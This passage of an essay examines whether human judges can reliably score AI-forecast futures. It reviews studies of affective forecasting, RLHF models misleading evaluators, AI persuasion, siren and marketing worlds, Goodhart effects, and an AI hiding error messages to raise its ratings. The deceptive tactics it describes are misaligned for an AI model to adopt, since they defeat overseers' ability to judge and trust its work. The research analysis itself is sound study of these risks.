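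The objection is strongest if nobody could tell the difference even in principle. Of the four outcomes, only the unconscious society might meet this condition, and only on some views of consciousness. If experience is a further fact, beyond anything that physics or behaviour could reveal, such a society could be worse even though no investigation would ever show it. A judge could still act on this possibility by preferring trajectories that do not replace every biological human with beings that might not be conscious. But no improvement in forecasting or cross-examination would make such a future recognisable, so it would be unfair to blame the judge for missing it.

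The answer changes if value depends on what people would endorse on reflection. MacAskill often writes as if there were a correct moral view, but he says that readers who reject this can usually substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. On that account, if no amount of reflection would lead anyone to prefer flourishing to some other future, the other future is not worse. People today could still misjudge a future, because they have not done that reflection and may approve something they would reject afterward.

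It then matters whose reflection counts. People engineered to love their circumstances might consistently endorse them after years of careful thought. They are flourishing if their own reflection decides the matter, but they may not be if the reflection of today's judge does, and that judge would have to explain why their own upbringing shaped their values in a more trustworthy way. Reflection may not lead people today to agree either. Moorhouse contrasts those who want the future to remain recognisably human with those who think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. One group might judge a trajectory to be a success while the other judges it to be flourishing-prime.

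Someone could therefore reasonably dismiss much of this list. A functionalist who thinks only satisfied wants matter, and who does not care how large civilisation becomes, would see little wrong with contented ems, engineered preferences or common-sense utopia. They would still have reason to worry about lost influence. If comfortable people depend on systems that can now run without them, they may one day be unable to get food, which is bad on any ordinary theory of value.

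## How well do people judge when their judgement can be checked?

Researchers can't test whether people judge distant futures correctly, because they can't wait to see how those futures turn out. They can check smaller judgements, such as how a student will feel after an election or whether a computer program works. People get many of these wrong, but how much that matters for the plan depends on the kind of mistake.

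Suppose a trajectory deserves 60 points. If one judge gives it 52 and another gives it 69 for no particular reason, they are making *random errors*, which mostly cancel out when enough people judge. If a typical error is 10 points and the judges err independently, the average of 100 scores will typically be off by about 1 point. If the judges instead score every trajectory 15 points too low, they have a *correctable bias*. Anyone who measures the bias can add the points back, and it doesn't change which trajectory scores highest because it is the same for all of them.

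An *exploitable error* depends on something an AI can change. Suppose judges give 10 extra points to any forecast in which people smile. An AI trained on their scores can earn those points by making people smile, whether or not their lives improve. Asking more judges does not help if they all like smiles. Subtracting the 10 points may work at first, but the AI may then learn to produce another sign of happiness that nobody has corrected for. The same error would do little harm in an opinion poll, where nobody uses the answers to decide what to show people next.

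### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call people's predictions of their own future emotions *affective forecasts*, and can check them by asking the same people how they feel after the event. In six studies, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998, *Immune Neglect*) found that people overestimated how long bad events would upset them. The events included the end of a romance, an electoral defeat and failure to get tenure (a permanent academic post). People did not realise how well their own minds would reduce their distress.

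Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe another cause, *focalism*, the tendency to overestimate how much one will think about an event. Football fans who imagine their team winning think only about the game and forget that they will also have deadlines at work. This leads to an *impact bias*, where people expect events to affect their feelings more strongly and for longer than they do.

Critics think the usual experiment makes people look worse at predicting their own feelings than they are. In *Accuracy and artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues studied 394 American students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the election, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won. Within three days of his victory, half of them reported how happy they were in general, and the other half how happy they were about the result.

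General happiness correlated with the predictions at only 0.30, and both Obama's and McCain's supporters had predicted stronger feelings than they reported. Happiness about the election result correlated with the predictions at 0.89. Obama's supporters were slightly happier about the result than they had predicted, and McCain's were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Part of the 0.89 comes from combining the two groups, since anyone could have guessed which would be happier, but Levine and colleagues also combined them to calculate the 0.30.

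The students may also have misunderstood what they were predicting. In a follow-up, 99 students predicted how happy they would be "in general" if their candidate won the next election. Between 75% and 81% of them, depending on the wording of the options, said they had taken this to mean how they would feel about the election. A typical experiment would compare that prediction with their overall mood and count the difference as an error.

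Wilson and Gilbert disputed this in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), accusing the critics of leaving contrary studies out of a review of earlier research and misclassifying others. For people who report their feelings about a specific event right after it, the critics, Levine, Lench and colleagues, put the average overestimate at about zero in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). Wilson and Gilbert recoded the studies and put it at 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Only seven studies fell into this category, so neither side's estimate is very secure.

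Levine and colleagues also reran one of the 1998 experiments, in which people predict how bad they will feel after reading about a child's death. The average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who reported their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who first answered a few questions about how well written the article was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. People predicted roughly how they would feel immediately after reading, but they underestimated how quickly the feeling would fade once something else had their attention.

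Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. A judge who looks at a forecast of a society without families could make the same mistake by focusing on the missing families, when the inhabitants mostly think about everyday things. This bias looks correctable, since the judge can ask the predictor how people feel on an ordinary afternoon instead of guessing.

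The predictor would also do the part that the students did worst, which was forecasting what would happen. In another of the 2012 studies, 60% of students expected a grade in the A range on a psychology exam and 18% got one. They were much better at predicting how they would feel about a given grade, and the plan only asks people to react to forecast outcomes. Still, knowing how you will feel about a future doesn't tell you whether it is good, and these students were looking only a few weeks ahead in their own lives, at events that didn't change what they cared about.

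### Predicting one's own values

People may be worse at foreseeing changes in what they care about. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Participants reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, predicted how much they would change over the next ten, or did both. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on. According to SciTechDaily, participants were also willing to pay far too much for a future chance to enjoy something they currently liked.

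The study did not follow anyone for ten years. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) objects that the study has no data on how much people actually changed, only their memories of what they used to be like. If people exaggerate how different they once were, the gap could appear even if their predictions are right.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which Berreby reported on the website Big Think. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of changing their favourite food over the next decade, and the same chance for music, hobbies, friends and holidays. For each of the five, the best single guess is "no change". But on average 1.5 of them will change, and if the changes are independent, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will. Ten years later, this person will probably report more change than they predicted, although every prediction was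 reasonable. Ellenberg thinks only the personality part of the research makes a fair comparison, because there people estimated the amount of past and future change.

The personality result is therefore the best evidence for the illusion, but it still depends on memory. If the illusion is real, it could lead judges to treat their present values as final and to see any large change in a forecast as a sign of manipulation. They would then reject some good futures in which people had simply grown up. But the social psychologist Leaf Van Boven told SciTechDaily that people don't have this illusion about others, so judges might make the mistake only when considering their own future selves, not when scoring a forecast about strangers.

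### Approving of a future society

*Collective Futures* (Bain and colleagues, 2013), which Hanson cites, is closer to the judge's task because it is about whole societies. Participants imagined 2050 after a particular change, such as the legalisation of marijuana, and described how society would differ from today's. Hanson reports the finding that people care mostly about the warmth and honesty of future people. This finding comes from comparing the descriptions with how strongly each participant supported the change.

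This cannot show that anyone judged badly, because there is no right answer to compare with their opinions. It also doesn't show whether the opinion or the prediction came first, since people who already dislike a policy may imagine that it will make everyone nasty.

But if warmth drives approval, judges are relying on a feature that several of the worst futures would share. The unconscious ems and the comfortable people with no say could both seem warm and kind. It is reasonable to value kindness, but an AI trained on approval could learn that showing a lot of kindness is the easiest way to get a high score.

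### Checking an AI's answers

Something similar may happen when people train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers then train the first model to score highly with the second. The plan has almost the same structure, since it also looks for whatever scores well with an imitation of the judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes an AI's mistakes harder to catch.

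Wen and colleagues used two small language models, which are now old. One answered questions about stories several thousand words long, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. To check the answers, they hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question and could consult the story. Ten students who knew the programming language checked the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the model had produced an answer or program before or after RLHF.

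Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points after RLHF, while the share of answers that were correct hardly changed. The evaluators had become much more likely to accept wrong answers:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved (before → after) | All verdicts that were mistaken (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Imitated ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
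| Questions about stories | Imitated preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they had not become lazier. The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote.

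The programming results also show that the student evaluators tended to make the same mistakes. An evaluator's verdict correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct. If their mistakes had been independent, two evaluators' verdicts on the same program should have correlated at about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49), but they correlated at 0.63. Adding more evaluators would therefore have removed only a small part of the error. A crude automatic score, based only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, correlated with the verdicts at 0.59, so it predicted them better than the program's actual correctness did.

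Exploitable errors matter most for the plan because they can grow as the AI becomes more capable and its search finds more of the cases in which people are wrong. Surveys of how often people err on ordinary examples would not reveal this, since the AI would no longer be producing ordinary examples. Correctable biases, by contrast, shrink as researchers measure them. Random errors in the judge's scores also shrink as more people judge, though picking the highest of many noisy scores still favours trajectories that somebody has overrated.

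### Did the training really do that?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge Wen and colleagues' results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their average length. About 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was given no story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

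A model in that position can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time and mainly learned to make its argument sound good. When they repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, the complete stories and some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose, although it had in the original experiment.

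The critics did not repeat the study's human evaluation or the other two experiments. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, because the training cut off around a third of the problems. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of their critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this fault explained most of the programming result. But only ten students took part in that experiment, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

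Wen and colleagues replied that many companies shorten their training texts too. They said they had deliberately hidden the story from the reward model, because real supervisors often have no time to check an answer against a long document. The critics answered that the paper never mentioned this and had presented its setup as standard practice. They agree that training on human approval clearly gives an AI an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback.

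The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about people much less. The evaluators could read the whole story, and they approved about 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers once a model had learned to sound right. The faulty experiment may even be the better guide to flourishing-prime. In the repaired version, the reward model had access to the evidence, and giving correct answers was an effective way to score well. In the original, the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from merely plausible ones. A judge who cannot tell flourishing from flourishing-prime is in the same position as the original reward model, even without a coding error.

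Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs from the programming model's internal state. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Here it did little better than guessing, possibly because the model did not internally represent its programs as incorrect.

### Judging while an AI argues

More recent systems can shift people's opinions in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They did not know which they were talking to.

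The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

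Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed, in messages of about 50 words instead of almost 300. This restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved.

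The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

Hearing thirty-seven facts can be a good reason to change your mind, and giving money to Save the Children isn't poor judgement. But false claims worked about as well as true ones, which is worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt that they had learned just as much from false claims. Training an AI only to persuade people in such conversations would therefore do little to favour true claims over false ones.

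An honest predictor would remove false claims, but this may not be enough. Someone arguing for a trajectory could still choose which true facts to mention, and present more than the judge has time to consider. The experiments do not show how well these tactics would work on their own, because the AI systems were free to make things up.

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months. This is reassuring for elections that are a year away, but less so for a judge who scores a trajectory on the day of the conversation, since the AI may have acted long before the judge has second thoughts.

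The participants were also easier to influence than a careful judge would be. They were paid volunteers in short text chats with a stranger, with no colleagues to consult and little at stake. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less).

### When people do better

The same experiments contain some evidence of good judgement. In the story task, three to five readers with no time limit decided the correct answer to each question. Evaluators with three minutes disagreed with those readers more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, when chance would have produced 50%, so much of their difficulty probably came from the time limit. The comparison favours the untimed readers, because the study treated their answers as correct without testing them, but they could reread the text as often as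 they liked.

The training reward also matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct rather than for seeming correct, it gave more correct answers, and evaluators missed its remaining mistakes far less often. People can catch a fair number of errors when those errors haven't been selected for being hard to catch. But rewarding correctness requires correct answers to train on, and no one has a set of futures with correct scores.

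The people who did well usually also had a clear question. Students who reported how they felt about the election, rather than how they felt in general, had predicted those feelings accurately. A judge could likewise replace "is this future good?" with narrower questions, like those on Nussbaum's list. People can also use AI to help them check AI, for example by having two systems debate each other, and some of these methods might make up for a lack of time or expertise.

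Time helped the patient readers because the answer was in the story. A judge who spent a year on a single forecast could learn much more about how people live without families and how they came to live that way. But the judge would still have to decide whether that future was good, with no text containing the answer and no result a few weeks later to show whether the decision was right.

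## Does searching for the best-looking future make mistakes worse?

Under the plan, the AI compares far more trajectories than any person could look at and carries out the one with the highest score. A judge can be right about almost every trajectory and still be wrong about the one the AI chooses, because a mistake that inflates a trajectory's score also makes the AI more likely to choose it. Stuart Armstrong explored this problem in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 LessWrong post. The post grew out of Christiano's "indirect normativity", a proposal to define an AI's goal by the outcome of human reflection.

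### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong starts by imagining an evil AI that people have restricted to proposing future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People then decide whether to go ahead. The AI must make its proposals honestly, so it can cause harm only through its choice of which worlds to propose.

People judge the worlds by what Armstrong calls *inspection criteria*. These include their values and everything they do to investigate, such as choosing which parts of a world to look at and which statistics to ask for, and following up suspicions. In the plan, the inspection criteria are everything that goes into the score *H*(*t*). Even very thorough criteria are much simpler than a whole future universe, so the AI has plenty of room to put terrible things where nobody will find them. A *siren world* looks irresistible to its inspectors but conceals as much misery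 as possible.

Armstrong describes a siren world that he thinks might fool him. At first it looks complicated and wrong, but with a hint of something worth understanding. The longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand his own values, including some he had never put into words, and every doubt leads to an insight that resolves it. With an honest predictor, the judge could expose cruder siren worlds by asking whether anyone there is in agony. Honest answers would help less if the judge had no concept of the harm.

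The evil AI is only an illustration. If an AI could design such a world, the world is possible, and a search through all possible worlds would eventually find it without anyone intending harm. Armstrong accepts that siren worlds are rare, since it should be easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and also build everything needed to hide their misery.

Armstrong also worries about *marketing worlds*, the worlds that score highest for seeming good. They sacrifice being good wherever it conflicts with looking good, though they need not conceal anything evil. People in a marketing world might spend all day announcing that they are happy in case somebody is watching, which people in a good world wouldn't do. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for an inspector's approval, one with a population of happy, independent people and the other with puppets that it can make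 appear to feel anything. If the inspector can't recognise the puppets, the superintelligence that controls them has the advantage on any scale that both competitors know about.

Armstrong sees this as a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Adding another check doesn't solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass that check too. But a check that most bad worlds fail is still useful, because it leaves fewer of them for the search to find.

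### How much searching is too much?

A simple model shows why a rare mistake can matter. In the model, each world has a true value *V*, and the judge gives it a score *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is the judge's error. *V* and *E* are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Worlds are then worth 0 on average, and only about one in 740 is worth more than 3.

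Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a world with score *S* has an expected value of *S*/2. The judge badly overrates the best-looking world, but searching more still helps. The best-looking of a million worlds has an average score of about 6.9 and an average value of about 3.4, while the best-looking of a billion has an average score of about 8.6 and an average value of about 4.3.

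Now suppose one world in a billion is a siren that scores 12 and is worth −100. Only about one ordinary world in 10¹⁷ scores that high, so a search of any realistic size will pick a siren if it includes one. The chance that a search of *n* worlds includes at least one siren is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ.

| Worlds searched | Average value of the winner without sirens | Chance of meeting a siren | Average value of the winner with sirens |
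|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.0001% | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 0.1% | 3.3 |
| 33.5 million | 3.9 | 3.3% | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 4.3 | 63% | −62 |

For a million worlds, the last column is 0.999 × 3.44 − 0.001 × 100, or about 3.3. For a billion, it is 0.37 × 4.3 − 0.63 × 100, or about −62. Searching a thousand times as many worlds adds only about one point of value, but the chance of finding a siren rises almost in proportion to the number of worlds until finding one is close to certain. With these numbers, the best search covers about 1.4 million worlds, and a search of more than about 39 million does worse on average than picking a world at random.

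The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. If the sirens scored 5 instead of 12, ordinary worlds would beat them in any large search, so they would do no harm. If only one world in 10¹⁵ were a siren, a search of a billion worlds would include one only about once in a million searches. The value of −100 matters less. If the worlds that score 12 were worth nothing instead, as a marketing world full of puppets might be, searching a billion worlds would give an average value of about 1.6, still less than half of what searching a million would give.

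In this model, a search of 10¹⁸ worlds would again pick a good one, because it would include about ten ordinary worlds that score above 12, and the winner would be worth about 6. This happens only because every siren scores exactly 12. A judge who knew that could reject anything that scored more than 10. Real sirens would presumably have a range of scores, and if some scored far above any ordinary world, searching more worlds would not help.

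### The optimizer's curse

Even without sirens, the winner in this model is worth only half its score. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Optimizer's curse*, someone chooses between three options that are all worth 0. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With 30 such options, the expected shortfall would be about 2.

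The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives new figures after a reader found an error in their simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the person chooses the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22). If they are two standard deviations apart, the person chooses the best one 92% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.21.

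The error in the optimizer's curse is expecting the chosen option to be as good as it looked, though it may still have been the right choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He agrees with a reader who compares the curse to the *winner's curse* in bidding for contracts, where the firm with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs and loses money.

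Choices do get worse when the judge is more uncertain about some options than others. Suppose a familiar future scores 4 and a very strange one scores 8, and the judge's typical error is 1 point for the familiar future but 3 points for the strange one. If true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of a future's value is its score divided by 1 plus the square of the typical error. That gives 4/2 = 2 for the familiar future and 8/10 = 0.8 for the strange one, so choosing by raw score would pick the wrong future. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected before looking, more strongly when the estimate is less reliable.

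Companies already correct for the tendency to overestimate whichever option looks best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its method beat existing ones in simulations and in real use at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A company can learn how far off its estimates tend to be by checking them against results, but nobody can do that for judgements about distant futures, so the judge would have to guess how much to discount them.

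Discounting would not catch the sirens either. If the judge halves every score, a siren's 12 becomes 6 and still ranks first. The judge needs to know that a 12 means something different from a 6, which requires some idea of what produces the highest scores.

### What the highest scores are made of

Two people with a combined height of more than four metres are probably both very tall, but if two people have a combined wealth of £2 billion, probably only one of them is a billionaire. Height has a *light-tailed* distribution, while wealth has a *heavy-tailed* one, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the same distinction determines whether choosing high scores leads to good outcomes.

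They also treat a score as the sum of true value and error, and ask how good the options scoring above some threshold are on average. Suppose error and value are independent. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and value has no upper limit, the average value of these options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and value is not, their average value eventually falls back to that of an option picked at random. A very high score is then like the £2 billion, in that one component, here the error, almost certainly accounts for it. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

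The siren example is worse, since its winner is worth −100 rather than 0. This can happen because error and value are no longer independent. The judge overrates a siren world, which is terrible, by 112. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of value either, so their reassuring result for light tails may not hold in practice.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two RLHF reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They had one or both of them score 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. But these samples are too small to rule out very rare mistakes. If one text in a billion fooled the model completely, 46,000 samples would have about a 0.005% chance of including one. They therefore also searched for text that the medium-sized model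 would score highly, and found only small improvements. This is better evidence, but it covers only one model and one search method.

### Would the best-looking world really be bad?

In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader repeatedly asked why a very high score should make a world less likely to be acceptable. The world that seems best probably isn't the best, but that doesn't make it worse than average. If score and value were completely unrelated among the acceptable worlds, picking the highest score would be no worse than picking an acceptable world at random. The reader thought even this assumption was too pessimistic, because the judge's score is supposed to track value.

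Armstrong answered that making a world look good takes resources away from making it good. If the judge values apples but the search counts bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples, since every orchard grows bananas. Another commenter suggested that a world's appearance and its actual quality may improve together at first but conflict once the world is close to perfect. Real improvements are then hard to find, while exploiting a human bias is about as easy as before.

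*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this answer some mathematical support. It studies judges who see only part of what an AI does. In one example, an AI installs software for a user and can hide the error messages. If the user sees no error, either the AI left the computer alone or it tried to install the software, failed and hid the message. Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 to the user and an untouched computer 0. If the user thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing happened, they will rate a hidden failure at −0.1 on average and a visible one at −1. Hiding the message therefore raises the AI's score by 0.9 without helping anyone.

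The judges in this model are more rational than real people, because their choices depend on the expected value of what they think happened. Lang and colleagues nevertheless prove that if the judge's observations follow predictably from what happened, training on the judge's choices favours whatever looks best to the judge. If the resulting behaviour isn't the best possible, it must have at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* makes things look better than they are, as in the example of the hidden error. *Overjustification* sacrifices some real value to make a good impression, as in a related example where the AI clutters the screen with overly detailed logs. Marketing worlds could have both faults, and the people who keep announcing their happiness are an example of overjustification.

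The proof shows that making a future look better can make it worse, but not by how much. The harm may be small if the judge sees nearly everything that matters. Lang and colleagues also find that correcting for what the judge can't see sometimes recovers the judge's real preferences, though this requires knowing what the judge believes about the hidden part. In other cases, the judge's choices are consistent with so many different preferences that the result could be arbitrarily bad.

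Another commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argued that the things people value go together. An AI that designs a fast, efficient car will make it aerodynamic even if nobody mentions aerodynamics, and a society with a very low abortion rate would probably also have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong replied that the lowest possible abortion rate would occur in a world where nobody conceives, or where there are no humans. The commenter said people could simply specify a free society with a low rate, since liberty is incompatible with total control over the inhabitants. Armstrong thought liberty would be extraordinarily difficult to define for a computer.

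The package argument works fairly well for values with a common cause, since wealth and education improve many other things, but it works badly for the puppets, because control over people's behaviour can produce every appearance at once. Armstrong's reply about defining liberty is less of a problem if people look at the trajectories themselves, though they would still have to recognise a subtle loss of liberty.

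A third commenter proposed measuring the problem by giving the AI only half of the things people care about and checking how often the worlds it finds also satisfy the other half. For example, the AI could search for futures that do well on half of Nussbaum's list, and people could then check those futures against the rest. If they often failed the hidden half, that would be strong evidence for marketing worlds. Success would be only moderately reassuring, because the things nobody has thought of may be less closely connected to the rest than the things people left out on purpose.

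Christiano commented that he didn't see why anyone would make the search more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an evaluation good enough to withstand that search would require people to have largely solved the problem of specifying human values. Armstrong's answer seems right for a single judge working unaided.

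### Searching less

Armstrong suggests optimising less. The judge could set a standard such as "yeah, that's really great" and choose at random among the worlds that meet it. This is *satisficing*, or settling for something good enough. One commenter proposed a simpler version: the AI looks through worlds in random order and stops at the first acceptable one. Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own idea of picking the best from a limited number of worlds.

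Armstrong argued that searching fewer worlds makes the AI less likely to choose a siren, because a single siren in the sample would outscore everything else. If one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren, a random search of 10¹⁰¹ worlds will almost certainly contain an acceptable world and no siren. He was replying to another reader, who thought a smaller search would change nothing because the proportion of sirens would be the same. The reader was right about the proportion, but it determines the risk only when the judge doesn't pick the highest-scoring world.

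If the judge takes the first acceptable world, the risk depends on the standard. In the worked example, the results would be:

| Lowest acceptable score | Worlds examined on average | Chance that the chosen world is a siren | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 430 | 0.00004% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 90,000 | 0.009% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 115 million | 11% | −8 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 99.9% | −100 |

A standard of 6 gives nearly the same value as picking the best-looking of a million worlds, with less than a tenth of the risk. But a judge who sets the standard slightly too high gets a disaster, and nobody would know in advance how high is too high. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues apply here too, because they model someone who picks at random from the options above a standard. When errors are heavy-tailed, a sufficiently high standard does no better than having none.

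How well satisficing works also depends on the order of the search. Armstrong concedes that it would not help against an evil AI, which could make sure that the first acceptable world was a siren. A harmless AI could cause a milder version of this problem. Efficient search programs keep adjusting their best attempt to raise its score instead of trying worlds at random, so the first acceptable world they find may be more likely than a typical acceptable world to have scored well because of the judge's mistakes.

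Chatbot developers use a different limit. They penalise a model for behaving differently from how it behaved before training, which should keep its answers close to the kind people know how to judge. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose people overrate some action by a million points. A model that took that action once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaved normally would gain 10 points on average and incur only a tiny penalty. Training might never find such a strategy, and it could not exist if scores had an upper limit. If the judge capped every score at "really great", all the worlds that reached the cap would tie, and choosing between them at random would amount to satisficing.

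Armstrong also suggests considering only futures that people could bring about through a few important decisions. With 25 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2²⁵ possible futures, or about 33.5 million. He expects this small set to contain acceptable worlds, because people chose the decisions for their importance. He also thinks it is very unlikely to contain a marketing world. But if one future in a billion is a siren, a search of this size has a 3.3% chance of including one, and its average value is only 0.5. The suggestion works if sirens are much rarer. At one in a trillion, the risk falls to about 0.003% and the average value is 3.9.

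Those calculations treat the futures as separate random draws, but futures that share a decision also share its consequences. Each answer to one of the 25 questions appears in half of the combinations. If answering yes to one question would eventually produce an AI that is very good at impressing inspectors, nearly 17 million of the futures contain that AI, and the highest-scoring future is probably one of them. Armstrong excludes this case by requiring that no AI people might switch on is trying to satisfy the inspection criteria. A commenter replied that people might not recognise the dangerous decision. For example, buying shares in a small AI company could lead, years later, to an AI whose goal is to exist, which gives it a reason to make the future containing it look good. Another commenter pointed out that AIs with slightly wrong goals are probably more common than AIs with perfect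 ones, and that their worlds might look like siren worlds. If so, bad worlds would be common among the acceptable ones, and satisficing would fail as well.

Armstrong has partly moved away from this position. When asked years later, he said he would now largely prefer an AI to take careful account of everything people know about their own uncertainty and preferences, but that some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

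Limiting the search to 25 yes-or-no decisions also removes much of the approach's appeal, since the AI could no longer find good plans that nobody had thought of. The owner of the SmartVault needed an AI because the actions that protect the diamond were too complicated for a person to work out. Someone who can write down all the options could still use the predictor to compare them.

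## Can today's judges defer to the people who live in the future?

A judge who can't tell whether a predicted future is good may want to ask the people who live in it. If a forecast shows a society without families, its inhabitants know whether they are lonely and how their children turn out, and they have any concepts developed since our time. An accurate predictor could forecast their answers. Christiano and colleagues consider doing this for an AI that gathers money and influence on people's behalf. Future people will be better placed to understand the complicated events of their time and to say whether the AI can do what they want, so it is natural to score a plan by how happy they will be with the result.

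But it may be much easier to manipulate people into being happy with a result than to achieve a good one, such as making money in a competitive economy. An AI that searches for plans that future people will approve of will find both plans that manipulate them and plans that achieve good results, and their approval doesn't show which is which.

### The paperclip advertisement

Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and chooses a ten-second advertisement for one viewer. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends his time making them. If an AI scores outcomes by the conclusions the viewer reaches after careful thought, this outcome scores very well, so the AI should help bring it about. The viewer can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. An AI that learns from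 his verdicts therefore has no reason to warn him about the advertisement.

He would not have objected to the advertisement beforehand either, because he doesn't know how advertisements affect his values and so hardly cares which one he sees. But he would object to the life it leads to, and so would almost all the versions of him who saw a different advertisement. Christiano and colleagues hope to use that disagreement to protect him.

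Under the original plan, the AI takes the action with the highest reward, *r* = *H*(*f*(*s*, *a*)), and the judge scores the forecast before anyone acts. In pure hindsight evaluation, real events take the place of *f*: the AI acts, and the people who have lived through the result score it. By then the action may have changed the people who do the scoring. (The predictor itself can safely learn from what happened after past actions. The danger is in letting the people affected decide what was good.)

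Suppose the AI has two options, and both groups score the results out of 10:

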